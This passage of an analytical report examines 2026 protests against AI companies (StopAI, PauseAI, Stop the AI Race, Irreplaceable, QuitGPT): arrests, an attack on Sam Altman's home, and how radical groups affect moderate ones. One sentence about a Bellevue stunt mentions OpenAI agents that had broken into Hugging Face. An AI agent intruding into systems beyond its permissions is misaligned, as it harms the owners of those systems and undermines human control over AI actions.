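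Other protesters did not shut StopAI out completely. It took part in a local "Stop the AI Race" protest in March 2026, four months after the lockdown.

The movement's relationship with OpenAI's employees is also likely to suffer lasting damage. Activists often want to talk to people who work at AI companies, and a few researchers did stop to listen during the London hunger strike. An employee who has had to hide a badge because of a threat from an activist will probably be warier of the next protester, who could easily be from PauseAI. OpenAI had called the police about StopAI long before November, but those protesters had sat down and waited for officers to arrive.

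Law enforcement could also become more interested in the movement. The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy. Investigators would then have a stronger reason to look at whom he had talked to, though this would not make PauseAI or StopAI suspects. People who heard about the investigation might hesitate to join a public server.

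Kaufmyn was convicted two months after the firebombing, but the timing is weak evidence that the attack made the jury harsher on her. Her prosecution had begun before the attack, and she had admitted chaining the doors.

PauseAI's losses are harder to identify. The attack came just before PauseCon and gave congressional offices an easy excuse to cancel on PauseAI US, but dozens of volunteers still had meetings to attend. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI Global's largest funder, published *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) on the day of the attack. In it, Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

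PauseAI Global was short of money for much of 2026. Donors may have been avoiding it, but grassroots AI groups were generally underfunded, and PauseAI Global had run on very little since it began. Separating the two explanations would require comparing its donations in the months before and after April with those of a similar group that had no link to the suspect. The attack at least did not prevent a surge in sign-ups to PauseAI's British chapter that September.

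Public opinion of AI itself was worsening. The Wall Street Journal described a "surge of anti-AI backlash" in July 2026, and attributed it to layoffs, data centres, chatbot-fuelled attacks and hacking tools. PauseAI's reputation could have fallen even as support for its cause rose, because people who distrust AI do not necessarily trust those who protest against it.

Advocates of ordinary regulation were in the strongest position, because they could condemn the attack and still argue that public fear was a reason to act. Schiff told The Verge that recent events could be "a constructive wake up call" for companies and policymakers, but stressed that this did not excuse violence. According to eWeek's summary, Altman himself thought the fear was justified, though he could easily have blamed the people who had been warning about his company.

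## Does StopAI still mark the radical edge of AI protest?

StopAI still makes the most extreme demand of any prominent AI protest group, but it no longer stands out for breaking the law. Between August and November 2026, police made about 21 arrests at three protests in Washington, New York and San Francisco. StopAI was visibly present only in San Francisco, where police made four of the arrests. Many of the other protesters were angrier about jobs, pensions or water than about extinction.

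### StopAI in 2026

By April 2026 StopAI had gone from one elected leader to five co-leaders. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader and the group's press coordinator, told Goldman that it would keep protesting at the San Francisco headquarters of the leading AI companies. About 20 people take part in its own events.

StopAI also said that month that its leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". The commitment about statements may be harder to keep, because one of its protesters had called a conference speaker a murderer. At StopAI's June press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He used this violent image to accuse the companies, and he urged people to respond with nonviolent action.

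It is unclear whether Guido Reichstadter, StopAI's best-known activist, still belongs to the group. StopAI said in April that it had removed him in 2025, but in June Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated" with the group, and he spoke at its press conference. StopAI may have quietly let him back in. More likely, he lost his position but kept protesting alongside his old colleagues, which would make both descriptions roughly right. StopAI doesn't seem to shun former members. At the same press conference, Wynd Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask Sam Kirchner, whom the group had expelled, to get in touch so that they could "go forward in unity".

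Reichstadter's exact status makes little difference to how outsiders see StopAI. On 19 November police arrested him for blocking the doors of Anthropic's headquarters, and Pho (2026) identified him as StopAI's co-founder in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, which is accurate whether or not he is still a member. As officers dragged one protester away, the crowd chanted "Stop AI!", which could have been the group's name or the crowd's demand.

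### Marches against the AI race

Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in 2025, now organises with the group Stop the AI Race. In March 2026 its supporters rallied at Anthropic's headquarters, then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Trazzi said they opposed AI that can automate AI research and improve itself, because it could cause human extinction. He called the march "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", Futurism reported. StopAI and Reichstadter both took part.

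Hundreds of people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and DeepMind on 11 July. Photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) show a large "Stop the AI Race" banner and a giant orange one reading "PAUSE AI". The orange banner doesn't prove that PauseAI US helped to organise the march. But if supporters of PauseAI and StopAI keep joining Stop the AI Race's events, onlookers will see them together, even though PauseAI US refuses to work with StopAI.

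Stop the AI Race can't count on large crowds either. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) reports that only about two dozen people came to the group's rally on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a big technology conference. The rally was on a Thursday morning, whereas the July march was on a Saturday. Still, PauseAI's surge in Britain came that same month, so the alarming news didn't draw large crowds everywhere.

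### New groups risk arrest

On 10 August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised the occupation with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that became famous for a 2018 sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office. It was one of many protests in more than 20 states that month calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". One sign read "OpenAI bought my Senator". Raya Gupta, a student organiser, told Wilkins that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or any power in politics.

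That Friday, as Kaufmyn reported to jail in San Francisco, protesters wearing hot pink "AI agent" vests walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they brought balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The joke was presumably about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Bishop called the stunt the local stop of a national campaign against AI expansion, and it drew national attention. The protesters shared StopAI's long-standing concern that people could lose control of AI, but they didn't chain any doors.

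Protests on Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November, led to arrests on both coasts. In New York, police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. A group called Stop Funding Billionaires argued that insiders would cash out and leave workers' retirement savings exposed to an AI bubble, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*. One of those arrested, who also objected to surveillance, military uses of AI and data centres' water use, wanted to "freeze reckless AI development" and refuse the companies a bailout. People can evidently want something close to a pause without mentioning extinction.

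The San Francisco protest was more like StopAI's earlier ones. More than 100 people came to Anthropic's headquarters, and many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Around noon, dozens sat or stood in the doorway, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). They included Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had sat with Reichstadter during his 2025 fast. Police arrested four people about two and a half hours later. A police lieutenant said they would be released with a ticket and a court date, Pho reported.

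Several well-connected critics of the industry also attended. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, was there, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), and Krueger gave a speech. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said governments should ban companies from developing technology that the companies themselves say endangers everyone. Coxon and Ladish came despite the prospect of a blockade and the visible presence of StopAI members, though this doesn't prove that either approved of blocking the doors.

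Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the same building. He wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI and put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty", according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Several people joined him on Thanksgiving for what Davis called a "non-meal". The emphasis on a treaty makes his demands sound more like PauseAI's than StopAI's, though most people would associate his method with Reichstadter.

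Callender was on his eighth day when Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. Nothing suggests that the company was responding to him. If outside pressure did contribute to the delay, Callender would share the credit with the people in the doorway and former employees like Coxon, and it would be hard to say how much StopAI deserved.

### "Freeze AI Now"

The October rallies had the broadest support and made the mildest demand for a halt. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the nonprofit that organised them, Irreplaceable, which launched in August. On 20 October its supporters rallied in 50 American cities and on college campuses. About two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", KQED reported.

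They wanted development to pause so that the public and Congress could set rules for AI. Congress could satisfy that demand by passing a law, whereas PauseAI would keep its pause in place until developers could guarantee safety. PauseAI would probably seem more radical by comparison. The rallies still had a link to people who worry about extinction, because Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke at the San Francisco one.

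### Krueger and Evitable

Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit warning that AI could cause human extinction. In August he called for regulation and moratoriums to halt AI development, saying in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), "We just don't know how to build it safely." This position is close to PauseAI's. But Sizemore described Evitable as loosely affiliated with StopAI, and Krueger has spoken at StopAI's press conference and urged people to take direct action.

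Krueger's case is therefore a small test of whether associating with StopAI damages a reputation. PauseAI US has kept away from StopAI to protect its own, while Krueger has stood beside StopAI's members in public. Two months after StopAI's press conference, he still appeared as an expert on Democracy Now!, which airs nationally on television and radio. But the program is sympathetic and also interviewed Kaufmyn from jail, so his appearance doesn't show that a Republican senator's office would be equally unconcerned about the association. An academic can also probably withstand more controversy than a lobbying group can.

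| Protest or group | Main demand | Method and size | Link to PauseAI or StopAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, March 2026 | An end to the race towards self-improving AI | A march between company offices | StopAI and Reichstadter took part |
| San Francisco march, July | An end to the AI race | A march of hundreds | Marchers carried a "PAUSE AI" banner |
| Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, August | That politicians "Dump Big Tech" | A lobby occupation by more than 30 students, with 13 arrests | None known |
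| Bellevue stunt, August | Opposition to AI expansion | Costumes and balloons in a lobby | None known |
| Irreplaceable, October | A freeze while Congress sets rules | Rallies in 50 cities, with about two dozen people in San Francisco | A Stop the AI Race organiser spoke |
| Nasdaq protest, November | A freeze, and no bailout | A blocked door, with at least four arrests | None known |
| Anthropic protest, November | A ban on recursive self-improvement | More than 100 people, dozens in the doorway and about four arrests | StopAI members attended, and police arrested Reichstadter |
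| Evitable | Regulation and moratoriums | Public advocacy; its founder supports nonviolent direct action | "Loosely affiliated" with StopAI, according to Sizemore |

### Does PauseAI look more ordinary now?

PauseAI's demand looks more ordinary than it did in 2024, mainly because so many others now ask for something similar. This doesn't depend on contrast with StopAI, since a politician who hears about a "freeze" from a union, a climate group and a student may find PauseAI's request familiar without knowing that StopAI exists. In March, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also listed PauseAI, somewhat unexpectedly, alongside the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest union federation, and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage.

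People inside the industry have also helped make these calls respectable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Her argument depended on their positions at those companies, and she could hardly have made it by citing protesters who had chained a door.

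The newcomers could also draw some support away from PauseAI. Someone who is angry about data centres can now join a rally against them without hearing about extinction. If many of PauseAI's recruits care more about such problems than about extinction, as seems true in Australia, Irreplaceable could attract them. PauseAI would then be left with those most worried about extinction, which might make it look more radical.

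### Is StopAI still needed as a radical flank?

StopAI still makes the most radical demands. Its written proposal would require destroying existing AI models, and none of the new protests was about that. Banning recursive self-improvement would stop one especially worrying kind of research but would not affect today's chatbots. But people seem to notice a group's methods more than its demands, at least in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, and StopAI's methods are now fairly common. The students' protest in Washington led to more arrests in one afternoon than StopAI's best-known blockade did.

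Most of this new lawbreaking came from climate and economic campaigners, whose groups already knew how to organise a sit-in. It is still unusual among people who mainly fear extinction. In December Pho was still asking whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures. StopAI is still close to the radical edge of AI safety activism, but it is only one of several disruptive groups in AI protest as a whole. Its members and friends also have experience that others lack. Reichstadter and Sorgen were both in Anthropic's doorway in November, and a group of newcomers might have been slower to sit down without them.

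The Washington occupation is also the closest AI protest has come to breaking the law for a demand milder than a halt. The students' complaints about jobs and political money overlap with those of many voters. If Insulate Britain is a good guide, attention to such a protest is more likely than attention to StopAI's blockades to help a bill in Congress.

### Can anyone still isolate StopAI's effect?

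StopAI's effect was hard to isolate when it was almost the only group blocking AI companies' doors, and it is much harder to isolate now. By late 2026, an ordinary reader had to distinguish PauseAI, StopAI, Stop the AI Race and "Freeze AI Now", some of which turn up at each other's events. Someone who dislikes the Washington occupation might blame any of them.

Hostile commentators have little reason to help readers tell protest groups apart. Eastman (2026) treated protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland as a single panic in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. This is only one opinion piece, but it shows that PauseAI could now suffer from association with protesters who were never involved with StopAI.

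Even without StopAI, some disruptive protest against AI companies would almost certainly have happened by August 2026. Sunrise was occupying politicians' offices years before StopAI existed, and it probably didn't need Kirchner's example to occupy OpenAI's lobby. StopAI's contribution was probably largest between its first blockade in October 2024 and the early months of 2026, when it had few imitators. Researchers looking for its effect on PauseAI's donations or meetings should concentrate on that period, although StopAI was even less well known then.

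A survey experiment could still separate StopAI's effect from that of other radical protesters if researchers added another news report about a PauseAI march followed by the students' occupation in Washington. If the occupation and StopAI's blockade changed support for PauseAI by the same amount, StopAI's name, history and demand for a permanent ban would matter little. If only the blockade reduced support, the more likely cause would be the groups' similar names or shared fear of extinction, and the new protesters would pose less risk to PauseAI than StopAI does.
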